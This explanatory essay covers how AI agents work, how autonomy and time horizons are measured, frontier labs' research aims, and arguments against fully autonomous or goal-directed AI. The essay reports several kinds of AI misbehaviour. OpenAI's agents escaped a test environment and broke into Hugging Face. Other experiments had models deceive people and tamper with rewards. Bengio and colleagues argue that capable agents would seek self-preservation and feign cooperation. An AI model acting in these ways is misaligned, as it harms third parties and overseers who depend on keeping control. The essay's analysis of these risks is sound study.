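# Company Research on Autonomous AI Agents and Its Relation to Academic Safety Research

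## What an AI agent is and who does research on agents

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and software that let it take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. A person might ask an agent to fix a bug, research a market or book a trip. The agent then reads files, runs commands, searches the web and sends messages until it finishes or gets stuck. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They sell agents and also use them internally, mainly to write software and do AI research.

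The same companies study what can go wrong with agents and publish some of their findings. Researchers at universities, non-profit institutes and government bodies work on many of the same questions, though they can usually see much less of the systems. How much anyone can rely on a company's account of its own agents depends a good deal on who else can check it.

### How a language model becomes an agent

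A language model assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment in a passage. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. This process changes only the passage. A developer turns the model into an agent by adding a scaffold (also called a harness), software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

For example, a user might ask an agent to fix a program that fails a test. The scaffold gives the model the user's request, a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command, and the format for calling them. The model outputs a call to run the tests. The scaffold recognises the call, runs the tests on a computer and adds the error message to the end of the text. It then runs the model again on the longer text, and the output may be a call to open the file named in the error message. The loop continues until the model outputs a final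 answer, the run reaches its limit on time or text, or a person stops it. The full sequence of actions and observations in one run is called a trajectory.

In the simplest design, that growing text is the agent's only memory. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, many scaffolds summarise the older parts. Some keep notes in files or databases that outlast the session. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, point out that a routine summary can silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", even without an attacker.

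The scaffold also affects how capable the agent looks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral scaffold and 99.9% with one adapted to the provider, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Because a test score reflects both the model and the scaffold, it is hard to interpret without knowing which scaffold was used.

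### Two ways to grade an agent

There is no agreed line between agents and other AI systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent, a broad definition that is easy to apply. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, describes systems by their degree of "agenticness" instead of drawing a line. It defines agenticness as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", and splits it into four components.

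- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. A system that correctly answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects.
- Environmental complexity is how complicated the settings are in which the system succeeds: how many fields, parties and tools they involve, and over how long a time. An expert at every board game has more of it than an expert at chess alone.
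- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. A human customer-service worker beats a rule-based phone menu here.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably reach its goals with limited human intervention. Their example is a car that can drive itself under certain conditions, set against one that needs a driver throughout.

None of this implies that the system is conscious or has goals of its own. Shavit and colleagues generally mean systems that pursue goals people have set.

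In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a University of Washington paper, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. They divide it into five levels according to the role left to the user. To show that the level can change while the model, tools and request stay the same, they run one request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) through all five.

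| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summaries and code when called on |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, the two divide the work, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but keeps asking for direction; the user can comment and pause it, with perhaps no way to take over |
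| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and contacts the user only when stuck, for instance at a login, or for sign-off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read the activity log and press an off-switch |

OpenAI's components describe what a system can do, while the Washington levels describe how someone has set it up to be used. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day, which gives it high autonomy and very little power to act. A far more capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. Even "independent execution", the component that sounds most like autonomy, is about whether a system could manage without help, and a system that could may still be required to consult its user.

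### Three cases

A chatbot with web search is a borderline case. It rates fairly high on goal complexity, since people ask it about anything, and it shows some adaptability when it revises a search after a poor result. But its environment is mostly pages to read, and it works alone for only one reply at a time. Under OpenAI's scheme it is therefore somewhat agentic, and there is no further fact about whether it is "really" an agent. Under the Washington scheme it is at level 1 as most people use it, because the user decides what to ask next and what to do with the answer. If its maker lets it turn one question into a long research report without checking back, it ranks much higher on that scale, even with the same model and search tool.

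The second case is a coding agent that asks before each command, as Anthropic's Claude Code does by default. It can plan a change across many files, run the tests and recover from errors, so it rates high on all of OpenAI's components. However, it does not fit any single level of autonomy. It needs the user's approval for every action, as at level 1, but it does the planning, which level 1 leaves to the user. Its division of labour matches level 3. Level 4 is named "approver", but an agent at that level consults the user only about obstacles and consequential steps.

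If the programmer then switches on automatic approval and goes to sleep, the agent's rating on OpenAI's scheme stays the same, because the model, tools and task have not changed. On the Washington scheme, the agent jumps to level 4 if it still stops at serious obstacles. It is not strictly at level 5, where users can do nothing except switch the agent off, because this user could type a correction at any time. But a grade based on design does not account for the user being asleep, which is what matters for whether anyone would catch a mistake during the night.

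This case also gives reason to doubt that autonomy is the developer's decision. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. The developer set the default and offered the option, but users chose when to turn it on. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had evidently stopped approving each step and instead watched the agent and intervened. But nobody is there to watch the overnight run.

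Feng and colleagues' proposed test for autonomy has a related difficulty. An evaluator would run the agent without help, then add user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a set success rate, and assign the autonomy level based on how much help it needed. A stronger model in the same design would need less help and so receive a higher level. The test therefore partly measures capability, which the definition was meant to set aside.

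### The parties in an agent's life

Shavit and colleagues name three parties who shape what an agent does. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the system around it, including the standing instructions, the connections to tools, and the interface. The user starts a particular run and sets its goal. A company can hold two roles or share one with another company. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI developed the model and ran the infrastructure, and an outside firm built the app, so the two are joint deployers. The customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user.

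The split matters because more than one party could usually have prevented a given harm. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the authority to make them, and the airline could have required a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and they offer seven practices as a first step towards agreeing on what each party should have done.

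### Who studies agents, and what they can see

Frontier labs see the most agent activity, though what they see depends on their role. Anthropic both develops and deploys Claude Code, so it can follow a session from start to finish, and it has analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. When another company builds an agent on Anthropic's model, Anthropic receives the requests one at a time and cannot reliably join them into a session. It could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered went through, or whether a person later reviewed the output. Privacy rules also kept its researchers from reading the underlying data, so they relied on Claude's classifications.

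Corporate research divisions, such as Microsoft Research, belong to larger firms that build AI into their products. When the firm deploys the system, its researchers can in principle see the full application, the human review and what happened afterwards, which a model developer misses. If the model came from another developer, they do not see how it was trained.

University researchers can use any public model by paying for access, and can examine the internals of models whose developers have released the trained parameters. They mostly study agents in environments they build themselves. Li and colleagues, from three universities, catalogued 40 tests of agent safety from 2023 to 2026 and found that the core of the field was concentrated in sandboxes, which are isolated mock-ups of the real setting. A university team can publish every task and trajectory from such a test, but it can see what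 customers' agents do only if a company or the customers share that information.

Non-profit evaluators specialise in testing. METR, which appears most often in company reports, does pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests of a system before its release or internal use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) remote access to the model and its raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers, plus written replies to a questionnaire. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had remote access for ten business days and did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. These tests show how a model behaves on METR's tasks before most customers have used it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers later spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, on terms that let the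 company redact the results.

Government institutes do similar work with public money. The UK AI Security Institute tests models and builds tools for other testers. METR (2026) runs its main task suite on Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software. Feng and colleagues suggest that either kind of body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Government institutes, too, mainly study models under test, while the companies that run deployed agents hold the records of what those agents do day to day.

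### How long a task agents can complete

The usual yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$ is

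$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half. With $\beta = 1$, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. The horizon measures difficulty and says nothing direct about running time: an agent that runs for eight hours overnight does not thereby have an eight-hour horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. By May 2026 the leading models had reached the top of the scale, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks are self-contained, mostly in software, and scored automatically, and the human times come from people new to the project. Figures from work inside the companies are much lower. By OpenAI's own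 count, reported by the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam adjusts OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and puts the horizon on real tasks at 80% success at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier for models than the step from 30 minutes to five hours. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of many hours on tidy software tasks and far less on ordinary work.

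## What companies want from research on agents

Agents do much better on tidy software tasks than on ordinary work, and companies have four main reasons to want to close that gap. They want agents that customers will pay for, agents that speed up science, agents that do AI research, and agents safe enough for customers and regulators to accept. Companies announce all four aims, but an announcement takes little effort, so projects, staff and money are better evidence of how much a company cares about each.

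### Agents that do paid work

The commercial aim is the easiest to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it said that the model had run on its own for 30 hours while building an entire software application, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5*. The figure is the company's own, and it measures how long the model ran, not how good the application was. But the announcement does show that Anthropic thought long stretches of work with little supervision would sell.

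Anthropic also uses its Economic Index, a series of reports, to estimate how much of each occupation Claude could do. It weights the tasks Claude covers by how often Claude succeeds at them and how much they matter to the job. If Claude covers only one task, which makes up 70% of a job, and succeeds at it 60% of the time, Claude's share of the job is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. On this measure, Claude can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so a company that sells this kind of labour has an obvious reason to work on long tasks.

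### Agents for science

Anthropic has two founding partners for its work on biology agents, both large American research institutes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic partners with leading research institutes to tackle biology's data bottleneck*, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) will build agents at its Janelia campus that connect experimental knowledge to laboratory instruments and analysis software. The Allen Institute is working on groups of agents that combine data from different sources and help design experiments. Anthropic says it is pursuing this work because laboratories now produce data faster than people can turn it into checked findings. It says the Allen Institute's systems could "compress months of manual analysis into hours", but no published measurements support this yet.

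These projects have named partners, so the scientific aim is real, but it is hard to separate from the commercial one because laboratories are also customers. The Decoder discusses the partnerships alongside Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, and Prism, OpenAI's workspace for scientific writing. Anthropic also says researchers will keep control of scientific direction, so these agents are a less ambitious project than the ones AI companies want for AI research.

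### Agents that do AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets the goal of an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the ends their developers intend. OpenAI expects such a system to make advanced AI cheaper and to help with safety research. It says these benefits do not settle whether anyone should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. It also says it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

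OpenAI's deadline for the automated researcher is March 2028. In September 2026 the company said it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate, so it covers an agent that finishes a three-day task once in five attempts as well as one that finishes it every time.

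OpenAI published two kinds of evidence with the claim. For task success, an automated classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, at most one working day, over half needed a person to step in at least once.

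Other evidence measures how much OpenAI uses agents. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress adds as much to this total as one that solves the problem in that time. High-level planning is still a minimal part of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and judge the results.

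Anthropic measures how much direction people give AI while it works. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The company's R&D Automation Index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* sets out the levels. AL0 is work without AI. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, work out a solution, test it and deploy it with no person involved.

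If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run went wrong, and then tells it which logs to read and which fix to try, the work is at AL3. If she only makes the request and checks the finished repair, it is at AL4. Anthropic used its own models to rate its internal work from records such as Slack messages. In August 2026, it rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. These percentages show who directed the work, but not whether it was good or how much sooner the next model will arrive because of it.

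METR tried to answer that last question from inside the company. It compared the recent growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that the scores are now rising about twice as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

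Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because they came from quick Slack polls and because one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company. Simple arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, and the steps follow one another, the whole process speeds up by

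$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

With $k = 12$ and $a = 0.55$, $S$ is about 2. Making slightly more than half the work twelve times faster would only double the overall pace, because most of the remaining time would be spent waiting for experiments, computing power and decisions.

METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot retrace most of the reasoning, either. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing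 that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but disagrees about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

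### An independent test of open-ended research

None of these company measures tests whether an agent can take a research question and answer it alone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called shadow evaluation. The study took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question and wrote its own paper, which researchers who had written the original papers graded as conference reviewers would. The agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

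One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table's data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, a separate budget for experiments, its own computer and access to the open web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

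The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for logistics, such as fixing a bug in the scaffold. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about failures had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The research was poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper scored 2 and the tables paper scored 1. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the experimental choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work. But both graders found the literature reviews impressive and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own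 early approaches.

According to the logs, both runs started reasonably but produced bad papers. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it discarded six approaches within 14 hours, based on tests too small to support such firm conclusions. It spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that what it had failed to build could not exist. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again. They also forgot instructions as the runs went on, and both papers exceeded the page limit set at the start. Each run used less than half of the $3,000.

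Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the first agent's problems. The new agent made the opposite budgeting mistake from the first, running out of money in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a more realistic dataset than the first agent had, but again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

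Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The AI tools' negative reviews give some reassurance about bias, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a tool that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. They also did not test Anthropic's strongest models. Their result applies only to mid-2026, and METR's evidence from Anthropic includes newer, unreleased systems.

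Even so, the test helps to show what OpenAI's two goals involve. It is consistent with the claim about the intern, because an intern works on well-defined tasks and has a person to say when an approach is hopeless, which the agents in the shadow evaluation did not have. An automated researcher would have to supply more of that judgement itself, and OpenAI's published data on task success doesn't measure it. But AI progress may speed up without agents that have good research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say so, and METR found that Anthropic's researchers were getting most of their acceleration from AI as an assistant.

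### Safety that customers and regulators will accept

Companies present safety partly as a condition for achieving their other goals. Shavit and colleagues expect agents to be broadly useful if society can integrate them responsibly. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* warns that without safe development, "a single catastrophic failure could halt progress for decades". It also proposes that developers publish their safety practices so that policymakers can judge whether more regulation is warranted, and praises this approach for preserving the private sector's agility. A company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also prefer light rules, and its statements alone can't show which concern influences it more.

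By Anthropic's count, safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, and about 12% of the part used for research driven by AI. Both figures cover only one week and depend on what Anthropic counted. Mint describes the total as safety work, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes it more narrowly as safety monitoring. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort. Training a large model uses enormous amounts of it, while a team that studies an agent's logs may need many people and few chips, so 6% could understate the company's commitment. Still, it is hard to argue from these numbers that safety is the main use of Anthropic's research computers.

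OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is a different sort of evidence, because the company gave something up. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it imposed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model at the time. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. OpenAI accepted a delay to its leading model for the sake of safety, but the shift to other models suggests that it was willing to change the order of its research and did not want to do less research overall.

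### Microsoft's twelve projects

Readers can compare a company's stated aims with the projects it funds. Microsoft Research runs the Agentic AI Research and Innovation programme, which pairs university researchers with its own. The programme's three goals are to turn research into high-value applications, to understand the foundations of agents (including planning, memory and knowledge of the world), and to ensure safety and responsibility. Microsoft does not sort the programme's twelve projects by goal, so the classification below is based on their titles.

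| Project | University | Closest goal |
|---|---|---|
| AgentGuard: Early-Warning and Routing for Predictable Agentic AI on Azure | Universitat Politècnica de València | Safety |
| Agentic Verifiers: Provably Safe Test-time scaling for Reasoning Models | Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur | Safety |
| CuRA: Culture-Conditioned Routing for Safe Agentic AI | Singapore University of Technology and Design | Safety |
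| Quantifying and Mitigating Emerging Risks in Multi-Agent Collaboration | Stanford | Safety |
| Towards the Psychological Security of Agentic AI | Cornell | Safety |
| Adaptive Agentic Robotic Systems | Washington | Foundations |
| Advancing Reasoning Capabilities in Agentic AI Systems | North Carolina, Chapel Hill | Foundations |
| From Task Solvers to Teammates (on agents' readiness to collaborate) | Northeastern | Foundations |
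| Physics-Guided Vision-Language World Models for Agentic 4D Scene Understanding | Technical University of Munich | Foundations |
| Towards Robust Generalization in Agentic AI via Environment Scaling | Columbia | Foundations |
| Visual episodic memory and use in agentic systems | Illinois, Urbana-Champaign | Foundations |
| Towards Autonomous and Reliable Supply Chains | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Applications |

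By this count, five of the twelve projects on Microsoft's list are about safety or security, a much larger share than safety gets of Anthropic's research computing. The comparison is loose because Microsoft's list gives no budgets and a small project counts as much as a large one. Only one title names an industry, and none names education, heritage conservation or space, which are Microsoft's own examples of high-value applications.

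Several of these labels could easily change. AgentGuard is meant to provide early warning and predictability on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Warning that an agent is about to delete the wrong files would prevent harm, but warning that it is about to waste an hour would mainly save the customer money. "Test-time scaling" in the Kharagpur project means using more computing power while a model answers a problem, a standard way to make models more capable. "Provably safe" might mean that the result harms nobody, or only that a checker has confirmed each step of the reasoning. "Psychological security" in the Cornell title could mean the security of people who use agents or the agents' own resistance to manipulation, but the project counts as safety or security either way.

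Of the other projects, the robotics one could be an application. The Columbia project aims at robust generalisation, which means that an agent still works in situations not covered in its training, and the supply-chain project has "reliable" in its title. Northeastern's project on teamwork may belong under Microsoft's safety goal, even though it looks like a study of capabilities, because Microsoft's description of that goal includes how workers direct agents, collaborate with them or take direction from them.

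The number of safety projects ranges from three to eight, depending mostly on whether making an agent work more dependably counts as safety research. The count is three without AgentGuard and the verifiers, and eight if they are included along with the Columbia, supply-chain and Northeastern projects.

Salesforce's *Fueling the Next Frontier* raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The company says its academic grants expose researchers to the problems its customers face and serve "Trusted AI". One of its three grants for 2025 pays for realistic simulated users, so that developers can find failures before real users do. This work is as useful for building a reliable product as it is for safety.

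### Is reliability research safety research?

Reliability here means how consistently an agent does what its user or deployer asked, across repeated runs and changing conditions. The argument that reliability research counts as safety research has four premises.

1. Many harms from agents happen because an agent fails to do what someone asked.
2. Reliability research makes those failures rarer per task.
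3. If failures become rarer per task, agents do less harm overall.
4. Research that reduces the harm agents do is safety research.

The first premise is well supported. The assistant that bought a plane ticket to Japan when its user wanted cheesecake ingredients did harm because it misunderstood the request. Similarly, the agents in the shadow evaluation acknowledged their instructions on day one and later ignored them, though the only result was that they broke a page limit. An agent that lost track of "do not touch the customer database" in the same way could do serious damage. A method that kept agents following their instructions would help in both cases.

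But the premise covers many harms, not all, and the exceptions include some of the worst. Suppose a criminal asks an agent to break into a hospital's network and encrypt the patient records. A reliable agent works around errors that would make an unreliable one lose its place or give up, so every improvement in reliability makes the outcome worse. A defender of the argument might count an agent as reliable only if it refuses uses its developer never intended, but reliability would then mean doing what is right rather than what someone asked. The argument would be true by definition and would not help anyone decide which research to fund. This defense also fails if the criminal runs the system and has removed the refusals. The same problem arises with a misaligned agent, because better memory, planning and recovery from errors help a system pursue any goal.

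The third premise overlooks how people respond. Total harm depends on how many tasks agents do ($N$), the chance of a harmful failure in each ($f$), and the average damage when one occurs ($c$):

$$H = N \times f \times c$$

Reliability research lowers $f$. Suppose it cuts harmful failures from 4% of tasks to 1%, and a firm that used to give its agents 100 tasks a week now gives them 1,000. Its harmful failures rise from four a week to ten. The damage per failure may also grow if people trust the agent with larger sums or stop watching it. This doesn't make the reliability work bad, since the firm also gets ten times as much done, but a falling failure rate alone doesn't show that the world has become safer.

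A finding about benchmarks casts doubt on the fourth premise. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues ran a large set of language models through standard capability tests, combined the results into one general capability score per model, and checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including tests of truthfulness and everyday moral judgement, on which more capable models did better. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, was much less tied to capability, and more capable models scored as less safe on a test of hazardous knowledge. "Safetywashing" is their name for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

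A benchmark can be useful even if it correlates highly with general capability, because if stronger models make fewer dangerous mistakes, the people who rely on them are better off. But companies will build more capable models anyway for their products, so safety money that buys the same improvement adds very little. Ren and colleagues therefore want safety research to aim for improvements that don't come with general capability. By that standard, a project that makes agents succeed more often by training them in more environments, as the Columbia title suggests, would have to show that it reduces some harm more than a stronger model would on its own.

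Some reliability research would probably pass. Kirgis and colleagues mention that frontier models in their earlier tests had become more accurate but were still poor at telling whether they had succeeded at a task. If that holds more widely, general progress has not yet made agents good at recognising their own failures, which is part of reliability. This ability also matters for safety, because an agent that detects a failure can stop and ask a person. AgentGuard's early warnings might help with this, and so might the Kharagpur verifiers, if they check whether an action is harmful as well as whether an answer is correct.

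## Whether more autonomy is the right goal

Most company research on agents assumes that agents should do more with less supervision. Two papers from February 2025 reject that goal. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should keep some control over every agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that research should turn to powerful AI that is not an agent. Bengio and his co-authors work at universities and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. But Mitchell and her co-authors wrote their paper at a company, Hugging Face, so the dispute is not simply between industry and academia.

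### The case for keeping some control

Mitchell and colleagues rank AI systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines. The last column of the table below illustrates their five levels with an invented shop that receives refund requests by email.

| Level | What the model determines | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | It summarises an email for a clerk |
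| Router | Which branch the program takes | It sorts emails into refunds and complaints |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | It picks the refund function and fills in the amount |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | It looks up orders, pays refunds and writes to customers until the case is closed |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself | It writes and runs a new program for handling refunds |

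Their argument has four premises.

1. At each higher level, people cede more control to the system.
2. The more control people cede, the greater the risk to them.
3. A system that can freely write and run its own code may override the limits people set for it.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against this, and systems under some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

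They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

The first premise follows from how they define the levels. To support the second, they collected claims about agents from research papers, industry surveys, product marketing and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. They then judged how each value changes as autonomy rises. Privacy, safety and security get worse, while efficiency could get better or worse. In the shop, a wrong summary wastes a minute of the clerk's time, but a multi-step agent that misreads an order may pay the wrong person and then email the wrong customer. This is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often or how badly. Autonomy is also only part of the risk, since Feng and colleagues' calculator agent is highly autonomous but can do very little harm.

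The third premise justifies drawing the line at the top level, since a steady rise in risk would be no reason to stop there rather than one level lower. At the four lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block all messages to outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a way to reach outsiders that nobody thought to block.

Mitchell and colleagues define the top level of autonomy in two ways. Their table includes any system that creates and runs new code. Claude Code does that, so it would count as fully autonomous even when a programmer approves every command. Their text adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a sandbox. The second definition fits their aim of keeping people in control much better, but it makes the classification depend on whether the sandbox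 actually contains the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A developer can evidently build an agent that is fully autonomous by the second definition without intending to.

On the fourth premise, Mitchell and colleagues consider the hope that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would help with problems such as hunger and climate change, and reply that people should still keep some control over it if anyone builds it. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by checking other warning systems. The example supports human control over irreversible decisions, but it is much weaker evidence on whether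 a person should have to approve each refund.

### The case against giving AI goals

Bengio and colleagues think a system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to threaten human control. Intelligence includes knowledge and reasoning. Affordances are ways to act on the world, which the calculator agent mostly lacks. A goal-directed system behaves in ways that favour some outcomes over others, as a chess program's moves favour winning. The leading companies are trying to combine all three properties, and Bengio and colleagues argue against this.

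1. Developers can't reliably give an agent the goals they intend. They may state a goal badly, or the agent may learn a different goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in training. An agent rewarded when a program passes its tests might learn to fix programs or learn to get tests passed, and nobody could tell which until it had a chance to edit the tests.
2. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent is likely to pursue them whatever its developers asked for.
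3. An agent much more capable than people could pursue them against human resistance. A weaker agent would do best to appear cooperative until it was strong enough. Bargains between rivals last when neither side can be sure of winning, and people would lose that protection.
4. The outcome could be as bad as human extinction, and nobody can estimate its probability well. In such cases the precautionary principle tells people to hold off until they know how to avoid the catastrophe.

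The first premise is well supported, including by experiments in which models deceived people or tried to tamper with their own rewards. The second is more open to doubt. Bengio and colleagues cite a formal result that self-preservation combined with reward tampering, where feasible, is the best strategy for maximising reward. But real agents may be far from perfect maximisers, and an agent that finishes a coding task and stops has little reason to stay switched on. They would answer that the danger grows with capability and computing power, so mild behaviour today is weak evidence about much stronger systems.

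The fourth premise also requires more than a severe risk, because waiting does harm too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could lead to such cures sooner, a delay would mean that people die who could have been saved, and the precautionary principle gives no obvious way to weigh those deaths against a small chance of extinction. The case for waiting is much stronger if a safer kind of AI could deliver many of the same benefits.

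### Scientist AI

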